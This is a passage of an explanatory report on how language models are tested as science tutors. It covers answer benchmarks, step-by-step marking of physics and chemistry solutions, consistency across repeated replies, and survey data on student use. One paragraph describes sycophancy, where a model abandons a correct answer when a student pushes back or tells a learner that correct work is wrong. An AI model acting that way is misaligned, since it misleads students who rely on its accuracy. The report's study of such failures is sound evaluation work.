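# Evaluating Language Models as Science Tutors: Tests of Answering and Explaining

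## What a science tutor must do, and how a model is tested for it

A large language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes replies to questions. School and university students use these models, usually through a chatbot like ChatGPT, to explain scientific ideas, check their homework or clear up confusion. Researchers in machine learning and education have built tests to find out how well models do this job. Most are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A smaller number are experiments with real learners. A model can answer science questions correctly and still explain the science badly, and a student can read a good explanation and learn little from it, so it matters whether a test measures answers, explanations or learning.

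### One student question

TutorEval, a benchmark from *Language Models as Science Tutors* (Chevalier, Geng and colleagues, 2024), consists of questions that students might ask about a textbook chapter. One example comes from a chapter on work, which is the energy that a force transfers to a moving object. The student asks whether the work that a force F does between two points x and y is "simply the integral of F along the segment".

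The student is nearly right. A force has a direction as well as a strength, and only the part of it that points along the path does work. For a straight path the formula is W = ∫ F·u ds, where u is an arrow of length one pointing from x to y, ds is a small step along the path, and F·u is the component of F in the direction of u. Suppose someone drags a sledge 2 metres over level snow, pulling with 10 newtons on a rope at 60 degrees to the ground. Adding up the whole force along the path gives 20 joules, but the work is 10 joules because the forward component of the pull is only half its strength (the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5).

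The tutor's first duty is therefore to get the physics right, and a plain "yes" does not do that. The question is also a mild case of a false-premise question, one that assumes something untrue. A model that accepts the premise may write a fluent paragraph based on the mistake.

The tutor then has to work out why the student wrote the sentence, and the sentence alone is of limited help. The student may have learned the formula for motion in one dimension, where the force lies along the path and the statement is true, may think that the full strength of a force always counts, or may know about components and have left out the dot. The expert who wrote the question also wrote two key points that a good reply must contain: the statement is imprecise, and the correct integral takes the component of F in the direction from x to y. A reply can cover both points without resolving the student's underlying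 confusion.

A tutor must also match the answer to the student's level. The chapter covers forces that vary along the path, so its readers know what an integral is and can probably follow the formula above. A fourteen-year-old would do better with the sledge example and no calculus. An answer about curved paths and conservative fields would be correct, but most readers of either age would not follow it.

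Finally, the tutor must decide how much to reveal. It can state the corrected formula, or it can ask what would happen to the sledge if the rope pulled straight up and let the student find the missing idea. Teachers call the second approach scaffolding, which means helping a student take the next step without taking it for them. Its opposite is answer disclosure, which means giving the solution when the student would learn more by working for it. Neither approach is right for everyone, since a student who only wants to check a formula before an exam may not need guided discovery. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* that solving a problem and teaching it are different goals, and that a model trained to be correct will usually give the full answer, while a good tutor often holds it back.

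### How many students ask

Many students already use chatbots this way. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the United Kingdom in December 2025. The share using AI tools for any purpose rose from 66% in the 2024 edition to 92% in 2025 and 95% in 2026. In the latest edition, 94% had used generative AI when preparing assessed work, and 61% had used it there to have concepts explained, the most common use.

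Chatbot use is almost as common among school pupils. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, found that 54% had used chatbots for help with schoolwork and 43% for help with maths problems. About a third thought that today's AI is better at teaching a skill than people who do so for a living, and about a quarter thought it worse. *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, which covers the latest round of international school tests run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that 46% of 15-year-olds across OECD member countries use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* adds that only 14% never or almost never use AI for any of the schoolwork purposes in the survey.

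*TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of students in an introductory Boston University course on statics, the mechanics of structures at rest. The share who used language models for the course at least weekly rose from 37% to 51% over the spring 2026 semester. By the end, 84.2% agreed that they could judge whether an AI-written solution to a mechanics problem was correct, but the survey did not test whether they could. Students who overestimate this ability have little protection from a wrong reply except the quality of the model.

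### Four claims about a tutor

Someone who calls a model a good science tutor may be making any of four claims. People often treat these claims as one, but each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | Correct final answers to many questions that were not in its training text |
| Its written explanation is sound | A check of the steps and statements in the reply, by a grader able to recognise an error |
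| The explanation suits this learner | Information about the learner's level and mistake, and a judgement of the reply against it |
| The learner can afterwards do more unaided | A test taken without the model, compared with the results of similar learners who had different help |

A model might reach the correct answer to the sledge problem, 10 joules, by using the false rule that half of any slanted pull goes into lifting, and so halving the force. With the rope at 30 degrees, the same rule would again give 10 joules, but the true figure is about 17. A student who copied the answer would get full marks for the homework and apply the false rule in the next exercise. A model can also explain components well and then make an arithmetic error in the last line, so a wrong final answer does not prove that the explanation was worthless.

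Suitability is harder to establish than soundness because it depends on the student, who is usually absent from the test. A grader who sees only the question about work has to guess which confusion prompted it. The student's written solution or a few lines of earlier conversation would narrow the possibilities. The student's next step would be even more useful, since going on to resolve the force correctly would suggest that the student had understood the explanation.

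Even that sign does not establish a learning gain, meaning an improvement in what a student can do unaided, as measured by a test. The student may have followed a hint that was still on the screen. A survey won't settle whether a model helps students learn, either. The OECD found that 15-year-olds who use AI for particular school tasks, such as summarising or drafting, score around 20 points lower in science than those who do not. But the OECD also explains that the gap may reflect which students take up AI and how they use it, so it does not show that chatbots lowered the scores. Separating the effect of the help from the kind of student who seeks it takes a controlled comparison, ideally one that assigns students to the model at random.

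Adak and colleagues arrange the evidence on AI tutors in a similar order, with five levels. The lowest is evidence about a single reply or component of the system. Next come judgements of teaching quality, then effects on the task or conversation, then learning gains measured with real learners, and finally transfer to new material or retention after a delay. They sorted 88 studies by the strongest level each one reached. Of these, 76 reached the second level or higher, only ten measured human learning, and one met the strict standard for transfer or delayed retention. Most of what researchers know about AI tutors therefore concerns the replies, though many of the studies were not designed to show that anybody learned.

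### The parts of a benchmark

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for an ability of interest. Its example is GSM8K, a set of word problems from primary-school mathematics. The task is to answer the problems, the metric is whether each answer matches the stored one, and the ability is multi-step reasoning. For tests of tutoring, it helps to divide these parts slightly further.

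The task is everything the model receives. It may be a question alone or come with a textbook chapter, a diagram or a student's attempted solution. The reply is what the model sends back, from a single letter to a page of explanation. The reference is what the tester decided in advance to count as right, such as the number 10 for the sledge, a worked solution, or an expert's key points. The scoring rule turns the reply and the reference into a mark. Some benchmarks split that mark into rubric criteria, which are pass-or-fail checks on the reply, often weighted. For the question about work, one criterion might be that the reply includes the direction of the force, and another that it prompts the student to try the next step.

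The aggregate score combines the marks from all the tasks. If each mark records only whether the final answer is correct, the aggregate is solution accuracy, the share of problems with a correct final answer. A model can give different replies to the same question, so a tester may average over several attempts, take the most frequent answer, or count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises testers in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to pick the method that fits what they want to measure. A student normally reads one reply, so an average over attempts comes closer to the student's experience than a score that requires only one success.

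The guide also covers two ways a benchmark can lose its value. If a model saw the questions during training, its score may be higher than it would be on new ones. A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that the best models all score near the top. A saturated benchmark may still be a useful check on weaker models, but it cannot show which of the best ones a student should prefer.

Benchmarks also differ in how long the exchange lasts. A single-turn test scores one reply to one prompt, while a multi-turn test runs over several exchanges, as tutoring normally does. A multi-turn test can show whether the model adjusts its help after the student's second attempt or gives the answer away on the third request, but it costs more to run and needs a person or a program to play the student.

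Conversation also exposes a model to pressure from the student. Suppose the model has correctly explained that the sledge takes 10 joules, and the student replies that all their friends got 20. If the model then drops its answer, it is showing sycophancy, which means giving in to what a user says or wants when the facts are against it. Apostolakis and colleagues note that when a learner doubts their own correct work, a sycophantic model may confidently tell them it is wrong. A tester can also apply this kind of pressure in a single message, without running a whole conversation.

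### Who gives the mark

Exact match is the simplest scoring method. A program compares the model's final answer with the reference and accepts it if the two agree, sometimes allowing a small margin for numbers. This takes little compute, gives the same result every time, and suits questions with one right answer. But it ignores the explanation, so the answer about the sledge would get full marks despite its nonsensical reasoning.

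A human expert can read the whole reply, notice that the reasoning would fail at 30 degrees, and judge whether a beginner could follow it. But experts are slow and expensive, and two good teachers may disagree about how much a tutor should have given away.

The third option is a judge model, a language model that grades another model's reply. It typically receives the question, the reply and a reference, such as the key points or a rubric, and returns a mark with reasons. A judge model can grade thousands of free-text explanations, but it can make mistakes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore recommends comparing its marks with human ones on a representative sample. The Network also warns that deciding to automate scoring tends to lead testers to measure whatever a machine can score easily. In tutoring, a machine can score the final number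 far more easily than the diagnosis of a student's confusion.

Psychologists say a test has construct validity when its scores support the claims people draw from them. A high exact-match score on problems like the one about the sledge is good evidence that a model can calculate work, but weak evidence that it could help the student who asked about the integral. Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmarks from conference papers published between 2018 and 2024. Of these benchmarks, 81% used exact match, and about two in five used only exact match. About 17% used judge models for at least part of the scoring, and 13% used human ratings.

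## Tests that score only the answer: school and university science questions

The *GPQA Diamond* results page from Vals AI, a company that tests models, includes a sample question about two quantum states that last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The model has to pick the energy gap that would let a physicist tell the states apart: 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts. A short-lived state's energy spreads over a range of roughly ħ/τ, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and τ is the lifetime. For the shorter-lived state this range is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, so only the gap of 10⁻⁴ is wide enough.

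The prompt tells the model to reason step by step and finish with a set phrase containing the letter of its chosen answer. A program finds that phrase and scores only the letter, by exact match, so the model's reasoning about lifetimes and energy spread does not affect the score.

Even with such a simple scoring rule, the result can depend on how the test is set up. In *The Metanym Game* (2026), twelve models took the same 198-question test with a cap on the length of their replies. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave no readable final letter on 103 questions, largely because the cap cut its replies short, and it scored 82 out of 198, or 41%. It got 86% of the other 95 questions right. The testers then raised the cap and asked the missing questions again. Developers also publish scores for their own models. Epoch AI, a research group, found that most of these scores for models from 2023 to 2025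 were close to its own measurements.

### From school quizzes to a saturated exam

ARC is a set of 7,787 multiple-choice questions from school science tests for pupils aged about 8 to 13. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, put 2,590 of them into a Challenge Set because two simple programs had both got them wrong. One program searched web text for a sentence that stated the answer, and the other chose the option whose words most often appeared near the words of the question. Both failed on a question about which property of a mineral you can see just by looking (its lustre), partly because "mineral" often appears near "hardness", a wrong option. A system earned one point for choosing the right option, or a fraction of a point if it chose several that included the right one. In 2018, no system did significantly better on the Challenge Set than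 random guessing, which scores 25%. *Learn to Explain* (2022) introduced ScienceQA, a set of about 21,000 multiple-choice questions that combine text and images, along with lectures and explanations. The paper judged the value of a model's written explanation by how much it improved the choice of answer, which for GPT-3 was 1.2%.

University questions followed in *SciBench* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023), which has 869 problems from ten college textbooks in physics, chemistry and mathematics. The model must produce a number rather than choose from options, and a program accepts any answer within 5% of the correct one. The best score at the time was 43.22%, by GPT-4 using Python code. In the same year David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, 448 four-option questions that experts in biology, physics and chemistry had designed to be hard to answer by searching the web. According to *Sanity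 Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in the relevant field get 65% of them right, skilled people from other fields get 34% after more than half an hour on the web, and GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out. The usual version today is GPQA Diamond, 198 questions that the expert checkers answered correctly but at most one in three non-experts did. On 1 September 2026 the best score in Vals AI's table was 95.45%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. Artificial Analysis ranks models on several dozen tests, but ARC, ScienceQA and SciBench are not among them. Researchers still use SciBench, for instance in *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents.

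Vals AI no longer runs GPQA Diamond on new models because the scores have saturated. The top eleven models in its table scored between 93.18% and 95.45%, a difference of fewer than five questions. The test has 198 questions, so a score near 95% has a margin of error of about three points either way, and the order of those eleven models means little.

The scores are still good evidence of knowledge. A model that knew a share k of the answers and guessed the rest from four options would score k + (1 − k)/4 on average, so it would need to know about 93% of the answers to average 95%. Familiarity with the published questions is harder to rule out than guessing. *VeRA* (2026) describes 871 altered versions of the GPQA Diamond questions, on which 16 models averaged 79.42%, compared with 79.27% on the originals. The similar averages are mildly reassuring, although the paper does not treat them as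 a test of familiarity, because language models had validated the answers to the new versions.

### A benchmark built on the school curriculum

*A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues, 2026) presents a test meant to show teachers how a model handles their pupils' syllabus. The test is based on the Next Generation Science Standards, which American schools widely use. Each standard describes something pupils should be able to do, such as using mathematics to relate the amplitude of a wave to its energy.

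Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, a language model, wrote pairs of questions and answers in 12 areas of science for both middle school and high school. The researchers aimed for about 100 pairs per area at each level, split almost evenly between recall, conceptual understanding and applied reasoning. Software removed near-duplicates and checked that the reading level fell between US grades 5 and 9 for middle school and between grades 5 and 13 for high school. A language model also checked that each item was appropriate. The process rejected and replaced 4,433 candidate questions for middle school and 1,770 for high school.

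Three judge models (Nemotron 3 Super, Gemini Flash 3 and OSS 120b) then independently checked whether each answer was correct and whether the pair matched its standard. Only items that all three approved stayed in, which left 1,078 middle-school and 1,150 high-school items.

Schroeder and colleagues gave the questions to nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware, so a school can use them without sending pupils' data elsewhere. Each model answered every question three times in its own words. Nemotron 3 Super compared each reply with the stored answer. It marked replies to recall questions right or wrong and scored the others 0, 0.5 or 1. The table gives the scores on the first attempt. Most of the names include the model's size in billions of parameters, the numerical values that it learns in training.

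| Model | Middle school | High school |
|---|---|---|
| OSS 120b | 98% | 98% |
| Gemma 4 31b | 98% | 98% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30b | 97% | 97% |
| OSS 20b | 94% | 96% |
| Llama 3.3 70b | 93% | 93% |
| Gemma 3 27b | 92% | 96% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 91% | 91% |
| Granite 3.3 8b | 83% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8b | 80% | 78% |

Seven of the nine models scored above 90% at both levels, and some small models did better than Llama 3.3 70b. The scores are much closer together than on harder questions, such as those in GPQA Diamond, where Vals AI reports 78.5% for OSS 120b, 68.9% for OSS 20b, 50.0% for Llama 3.3 70b and 44.2% for Mistral Small 3.1. On middle-school science, the same four models scored between 91% and 98%.

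Test designers describe each item by its difficulty and its discrimination. Difficulty is the share of test-takers who answer correctly, so a high value means an easy item. Discrimination measures how well the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and an item that everyone gets right has none. Schroeder and colleagues averaged both figures for each area and type of question, and the averages ranged from 0.86 to 1.00 for difficulty and from 0.00 to 0.24 for discrimination. They called an item trivial if at least 95% of the answers to it were correct. Trivial items made up 34% of the applied middle-school questions about Earth's place in the universe and all of the high-school recall questions on engineering design. The researchers ask whether their benchmark is too easy, and they suspect that scores are high because the models are strong, not because the items are faulty.

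### What the judges' veto does to the difficulty

Requiring all three judges to agree may also have made the test easier. The researchers dropped the 45 middle-school and 44 high-school items on which the judges disagreed. Dropping an item improves the test if the judges disagreed because the question was ambiguous or its stored answer was wrong. But they may also have disagreed because the question was hard and one of them got the science wrong. Since the judges are themselves language models, the rule tends to remove questions that are hard for language models. Clark and colleagues, by contrast, filled ARC's Challenge Set with questions that programs had got wrong.

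The veto has a limited effect on the overall scores, though. If all 45 disputed items had stayed in the middle-school test and the best model had failed every one, its score would have fallen from 98% to about 94%, so the veto cannot explain why most of the models scored above 90%. It matters more when comparing the three best models, which are within a point of each other, because the removed items may have been among the few that could separate them. OSS 120b also had an unusual advantage because it served as a judge and then took a test containing only questions it had approved.

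The study's human review covered only items that had been kept, although a science teacher could also have sorted the faulty items from the hard ones among those discarded. The reviewer, Yessy Eka Ambarwati, was one of the researchers. She had taught science in grades 7 to 12 for ten years and had not helped create the items. She checked 240 of the kept items, found no wrong answers, and judged that 236 matched their standards.

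The four exceptions were close to the right topic but missed what the standard requires pupils to do. For the standard on wave amplitude and energy, the model wrote a question about the unit of frequency. Another standard requires pupils to plan and conduct an investigation into how feedback keeps conditions in the body stable, but the question was about the difference between positive and negative feedback. Ambarwati also found no diagrams, graphs or data to interpret in her sample. High scores on this benchmark therefore show that a model can answer questions about the curriculum's content, but they are much weaker evidence that it could help a pupil read a graph or plan an experiment.

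### When a whole class asks the same thing

All of these scores are averages, and students who ask the same question may get different replies. Schroeder and colleagues found some variation of this kind. When they counted the majority verdict over three attempts instead of the first attempt, scores rose by up to five points. The nearly equal averages in *VeRA* don't rule out such variation, since a model can get one version of a question right and another wrong while its average stays the same.

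Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured consistency directly. Their benchmark has 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The tasks form 136 families, each with four closely related versions, and every model attempted every task six times. Each version's score is the chance that four of the six attempts, picked at random, are all correct. This is 1 if all six were correct, one third for five, one fifteenth for four, and zero for three or fewer. Multiplying the scores for the four versions gives the chance that sixteen replies, four to each version, are all correct. The five best models got 96% to 98% of tasks right on a single try but averaged only 85.8% on this stricter measure.

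Suppose four students ask a model the same question, word for word. Based on the averages for those five models, all four would get a correct answer on 95.5% of questions, and all four would get a wrong one on 2.2%. On only the remaining 2.3% would some be right and some wrong.

If the teacher hands out four versions of a problem with different details, and four students ask about each version, all sixteen students would get correct answers for 85.8% of problems. They would receive half a wrong answer per problem on average, but these errors are concentrated in about one problem in seven, where three or four students would get wrong answers on average. If the same number of errors fell at random, they would affect far more problems, and all sixteen students would be right only about 60% of the time.

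For each of the twelve best models, most of the families with any failure had failures in exactly one version, so the misled students would probably be the ones who shared that version. They could compare answers, find that they agreed and conclude that they were right. Asking the model again would also be a weak check, because about half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model failed on all six attempts.

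These figures probably exaggerate the problem for school science questions in plain text. The tasks in *Humanity's First Exam* are not school science, and Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model on a panel of earlier ones had failed. Errors in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers. People working alone got only about 91% of the original tasks right, so requiring sixteen correct replies out of sixteen is a demanding standard. But physics and biology homework often includes diagrams, and many students will not be using the best model on its slowest setting. When the testers lowered the reasoning effort of GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent model, the share of tasks it got right on all sixteen replies fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, got 68.7% of tasks right on a single try and 18.6% right on all sixteen.

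### What a final answer cannot show about an explanation

A model that gave the correct answer every time might still explain it badly, as with the false rule about the sledge. On the question about quantum states, it could choose 10⁻⁴ just because it is the widest gap and get the same mark as a model that worked out the energy spread from the lifetimes.

Wrong answers can also result from different kinds of mistakes. Wang and colleagues show two attempts by GPT-4, both of which earn zero, at a problem about the energy that an object radiates at two wavelengths. In one, the model wrote the correct formula but made an arithmetic mistake. In the other, it wrote a program that put a wavelength on the wrong side of a fraction. Kelly and colleagues found 132 failures, most of them by small models, in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of these, the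 model had derived the correct result before writing a different final answer.

Answer scores are still some guide to the quality of a model's working. In *K-12EduBench*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues tested 23 models on school questions in nine subjects and scored the written steps separately from the answers. They estimated each model's subject knowledge from its answers, and models with higher estimates also tended to write better solutions. But the estimates tracked answer accuracy more closely than the quality of the steps, so ranking models by their answers could put some in the wrong order for how well they explain.

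An answer score also does not measure whether the student could follow the reply. Schroeder and colleagues recorded the reading level of the models' replies but did not count it in the marks, so a correct reply could earn full marks even if it was too hard for a twelve-year-old to read. On the middle-school questions, Gemma 3 27b wrote at an average US grade level of 6.5. Granite 3.3 8b averaged 9.4, above the limit the researchers had set for the questions.

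## Correct answers with faulty working: marking physics and chemistry solutions step by step

Suppose a student asks a model how fast a ball is moving after it falls 5 metres from rest, ignoring air resistance and taking g, the acceleration due to gravity, as 10 m/s². The ball falls a height h = ½gt² in time t, so the fall takes 1 second and the final speed is v = gt, or 10 m/s. If the model wrongly calculates the time as the height divided by 5, it still gets 1 second and 10 m/s. Its reply gets full marks for the final answer, as the reply that used the false rule about the sledge did.

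From 20 metres, the false rule gives 4 seconds and 40 m/s, but the ball takes 2 seconds and reaches 20 m/s. The true time grows with the square root of the height, so a student who learns the rule will get the right answer only for a fall of 5 metres.

Students make the same kind of lucky mistake. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), a study of students' maths answers, found that right answers from faulty reasoning cluster in questions whose numbers let a common error produce the right answer. Two types of question produced 71% of the cases. One was (−8) − (−5), where a student who takes 5 from 8 and puts a minus sign in front gets the correct answer, −3. A tester could catch the false rule about the ball by changing the height, but nobody can foresee every false rule a model might use, which is a reason to mark the working instead.

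### How to mark the working

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *PhysReason*, used an early version of step marking on 1,200 problems from entrance exams and competitions. They split each reference solution into steps, each with a quantity to find, a formula and a value. A judge model looks for the passage in the reply that deals with each quantity, then gives half a mark for the formula and half for the value. The step score is the average over all the steps. For the ball, the reference might have one step for the time and one for the speed. A solution using the false rule would lose only half a mark, for its first formula, and so would score 0.75.

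This method has trouble with replies that solve the problem a different way. For example, a reply might equate the ball's initial potential energy, mgh, with its final kinetic energy, ½mv², to get v = √(2gh), which is again 10 m/s. That solution is sound, but a judge looking for the time of the fall will not find it.

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM-Physics*, deal with alternative routes by turning the reference solution into a graph, with arrows from each formula to the formulas that follow from it. A program, not a judge model, checks whether the formulas in a reply are mathematically equivalent to any in the graph. It gives every variable but one a random value, solves for the last one, and compares the results. When a formula matches, the reply gets credit for it and for everything it depends on. The step score is

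S = |M ∪ Anc(M)| / |F|

where M is the set of matched formulas, Anc(M) is the set of formulas they depend on, and F is the set of all formulas in the graph.

The energy solution reaches v = 10 m/s, the last formula in the graph, so it gets credit for all the others. A solution that uses the false rule reaches the same formula and gets the same credit. Every formula in the graph leads to a final answer, so a reply with the right final answers earns a full step score no matter how it got there. The method can show how far a wrong solution got before it failed, but it cannot detect faulty working behind a right answer.

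*PhysElite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, marks the steps the model actually wrote. Three judge models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro) each divide the reply into its main steps. A step earns 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if the idea is right but it has a slip or a missing condition, and 0 if it is wrong. The step score averages over steps and judges. The energy solution would get full marks, while the solution with the false rule would get 0 for the time and 1 for v = gt, or 0.5 overall. One drawback is that many easy steps in a reply can reduce the effect of a serious error on the score.

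Markers also need a policy on errors that a model corrects in its reply. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of research-level theoretical physics, allows an error if the reply explicitly corrects it, but does not allow an unresolved contradiction in a required argument. *OmniPhys* (2026), which uses physics questions from Chinese teaching materials, instructs its judge to treat a correct answer with no steps as a shortcut, and usually to penalize it.

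In chemistry, too, a wrong rule can give a right answer. A student who believes that one mole of fuel always makes one mole of water will be right about burning hydrogen but wrong about methane, which makes two. *ChemArgus* (2026) breaks each chemistry question into scoring points that are marked independently, so a false step loses marks even if the result is right. Software checks structures, equations and computed values, and it accepts different notations for the same molecule, such as CCO and OCC, which both represent ethanol in SMILES, a text notation for molecules. A judge model marks explanations of mechanisms and experiments point by point, and people review its low-confidence verdicts.

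### Answer scores beside step scores

*PhysElite* has 11,586 problems at the level of the physics Olympiads for school students. The problems come from the training material of 15 prize-winning students and include diagrams and worked solutions. Xu and colleagues tested 18 models in Chinese and English, without calculators or other tools. For comparison, they scored two or three trained contestants on each problem and kept the best result.

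| Solver | Final answers correct | Step score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.2 | 33.7% | 47.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.0% | 42.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.8% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 20.0% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 9.8% | 21.5% |
| Trained contestants | 48.5% | 65.2% |

All the step scores are higher than the answer scores, mostly because a solution with a wrong answer usually contains some correct steps. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find the thickness of a transparent film on glass from a graph of how much light passes through at each frequency. It derived the right formula but misread the spacing between the peaks as 10 terahertz instead of about 2.35, so it got 11.5 micrometres instead of about 50. The answer scored 0, but the five steps scored 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0.5, averaging 0.70. A student could have learned the method from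 those steps.

The judge gave the half mark for putting the misread number into the correct formula. In a gas-cycle problem, the same judge gave 0 to a step that carried forward an earlier mistake. An early mistake can therefore lose many more marks in one solution than in another. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026), a benchmark of engineering problems, tries to avoid penalising the same error twice by recording which stages of a solution depend on which.

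On *PhysElite*, Grok-4.2 got 33.7% of the answers right but fully completed only 21.8% of the problems. If full completion means that every step earned full marks, at least 35% of its right answers included a step that lost marks. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 gives about 40%. Average step scores do not show how many right answers had faulty working.

However, a step can lose marks without being false. One model correctly calculated the change in entropy when two balls at different temperatures touch. GPT-5.2 gave the step 0.5 because the reply did not explain the reversible path behind the formula, but a human expert gave it full marks.

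### How often a right answer hides a false step

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) give the clearest count in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. They chose 79 multi-step physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve them all in numbered steps. Physicists annotated 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, two language models annotated all 237 and debated the errors. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing who had proposed which label.

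A step counted as false if it contained a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's earlier reasoning. Omitting a proof or trying an approach and dropping it did not count. This tests only the written solution, and, as Yeadon and colleagues note, the written reasoning need not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

Of the 237 solutions, 154 reached the right answer, but 24 of those (16%) contained a false step.

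In most of these 24 solutions, the error did not affect the argument for the answer. Eight errors were in reasoning that the model later abandoned or corrected, and seven were in side remarks. Another seven were slips in arithmetic or algebra that did not change the result. Only two solutions, about 1% of those with right answers, depended on an invalid argument.

One of the two questions was about a violin fitted with a mute, a small weight that clips onto the bridge. It asked, among other things, whether a resonance frequency goes up or down. The model's answer, down, was correct, but its explanation was that the amplitude of the vibration decreases. The frequency actually goes down because the mute adds mass. The other question asked how many values in a spectrum lie below 14. The model's working included the false claim that two of them must be equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, both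 below 14, so the count was still right.

The 1% figure is more relevant to someone who only needs the answer. A student also reads the side remarks and the algebra, and may remember a false statement even if the answer did not depend on it. If we exclude the eight errors that the model abandoned or corrected, 16 solutions still contain a false statement, or about one in ten of those with right answers.

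These rates are rough. The physicists and the language models agreed on whether a solution contained an error in only 79% of the cases both had annotated, and the lead author had to decide the label for 16 of the 24. The annotators also knew the correct answers, so they may have been less likely to notice a subtle mistake in a solution that reached the right one. The questions are far harder than most homework, so the rate for problems like the falling ball is probably lower.

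### The commonest errors

Xu and colleagues sorted 100 wrong answers by Claude Opus 4.6 by type of error. The model misread the physical situation or its conditions in 31% of them and misapplied a physical law in 25%. Algebra mistakes accounted for 18%, unfinished solutions for 13%, misread geometry for 8%, and purely numerical mistakes, including errors in unit conversion, for 6%.

Zhao and colleagues looked at the first error in each solution by models from 2025. The main types were wrong or inconsistent assumptions, mistakes in algebra or calculation, and choosing the wrong physical model of the situation. Unit errors had their own category but were not among the main types.

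An example from Zhang and colleagues shows how easily a model can miss a condition. A car stops at a crossing for a line of children 6 metres long, who walk at 0.5 m/s across a road 6 metres wide. The model divided the width of the road by the speed and got 12 seconds for the crossing. But the last child starts 6 metres behind the first and must walk 12 metres, which takes 24 seconds. The formula and the arithmetic are correct, so a student checking only those would miss the error.

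The type of error also depends on the type of model. *SciVQR* (2026), a benchmark of science questions with images, found that models that write out long reasoning usually start from the right facts and go wrong when drawing conclusions from them, while those that don't more often start from a false premise. Recognising the topic seems to help little. In *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?*, marks for identifying the area of physics had almost no correlation (0.06) with marks for the final answer.

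### Whether the gap shrinks in stronger models

In *PhysElite*, step scores exceed answer scores by 12 points for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 15 for GPT-4o, 22 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 14 for Grok-4.2, so the gap does not shrink steadily as models improve. The ratio of step score to answer score does fall, from 2.4 for GPT-4o to 1.4 for Grok-4.2. The gap has to close eventually, because a model that gets nearly every answer right has few wrong solutions left in which to earn partial credit.

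Some published scores greatly understate how often newer models get the right final answer to physics problems. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check the models' apparent failures on six benchmarks. On a sample of 100 problems from *PRISM-Physics*, GPT-5.6-Sol originally got 13% of the final answers right. After the researchers removed 26 problems and replaced the rule-based grading program with a judge model, its score rose to 94.6%. Fable 5 rose from 7.5% to 84.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 11.3% to 87.8%.

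Rule-based programs can reject a correct answer because of how the model wrote it. On another benchmark, one such program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as the equivalent √6P/18. Ansari and colleagues did not mark the steps again, but the step scores in *PRISM-Physics* also rely on a program that matches formulas. The 54% step score that Zhao and colleagues reported for GPT-5, alongside 29% for its final answers, is therefore probably too low.

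The *PhysElite* scores also understate what models can do now, because the tested models are older and had no tools. When Xu and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 run Python code on 400 of the problems, its answer score rose by 15 points and its step score by 9.

It is less clear whether stronger models produce fewer right answers with faulty working. The 16% that Yeadon and colleagues found for newer models is well below the 35% to 40% implied by the *PhysElite* figures, but the problems were different and the marking was more lenient about missing explanations. As answers improve, though, students can catch a smaller share of the remaining errors by checking the result. Yeadon and colleagues found 107 solutions with a false step. A reliable answer key would have alerted a student to 83 of them, but not to the other 24.

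## TutorEval: questions students might ask about a textbook chapter

Step marking suits problems that have a worked solution, but many questions students ask a tutor have none. A student reading about hormones may ask why dehydration makes the blood more concentrated. A good reply is a short chain of reasons, with no final result to check.

Chevalier and colleagues built TutorEval, which includes the question about the work done by a force, to score replies of this kind. They objected that existing science benchmarks graded only final answers and did not resemble the way people ask models for help. Those benchmarks also did not require a model to read a long text, as it must when a student is stuck on a chapter. The researchers describe TutorEval as the first benchmark to combine long texts, free-form answers and knowledge of several sciences.

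### How researchers wrote the questions

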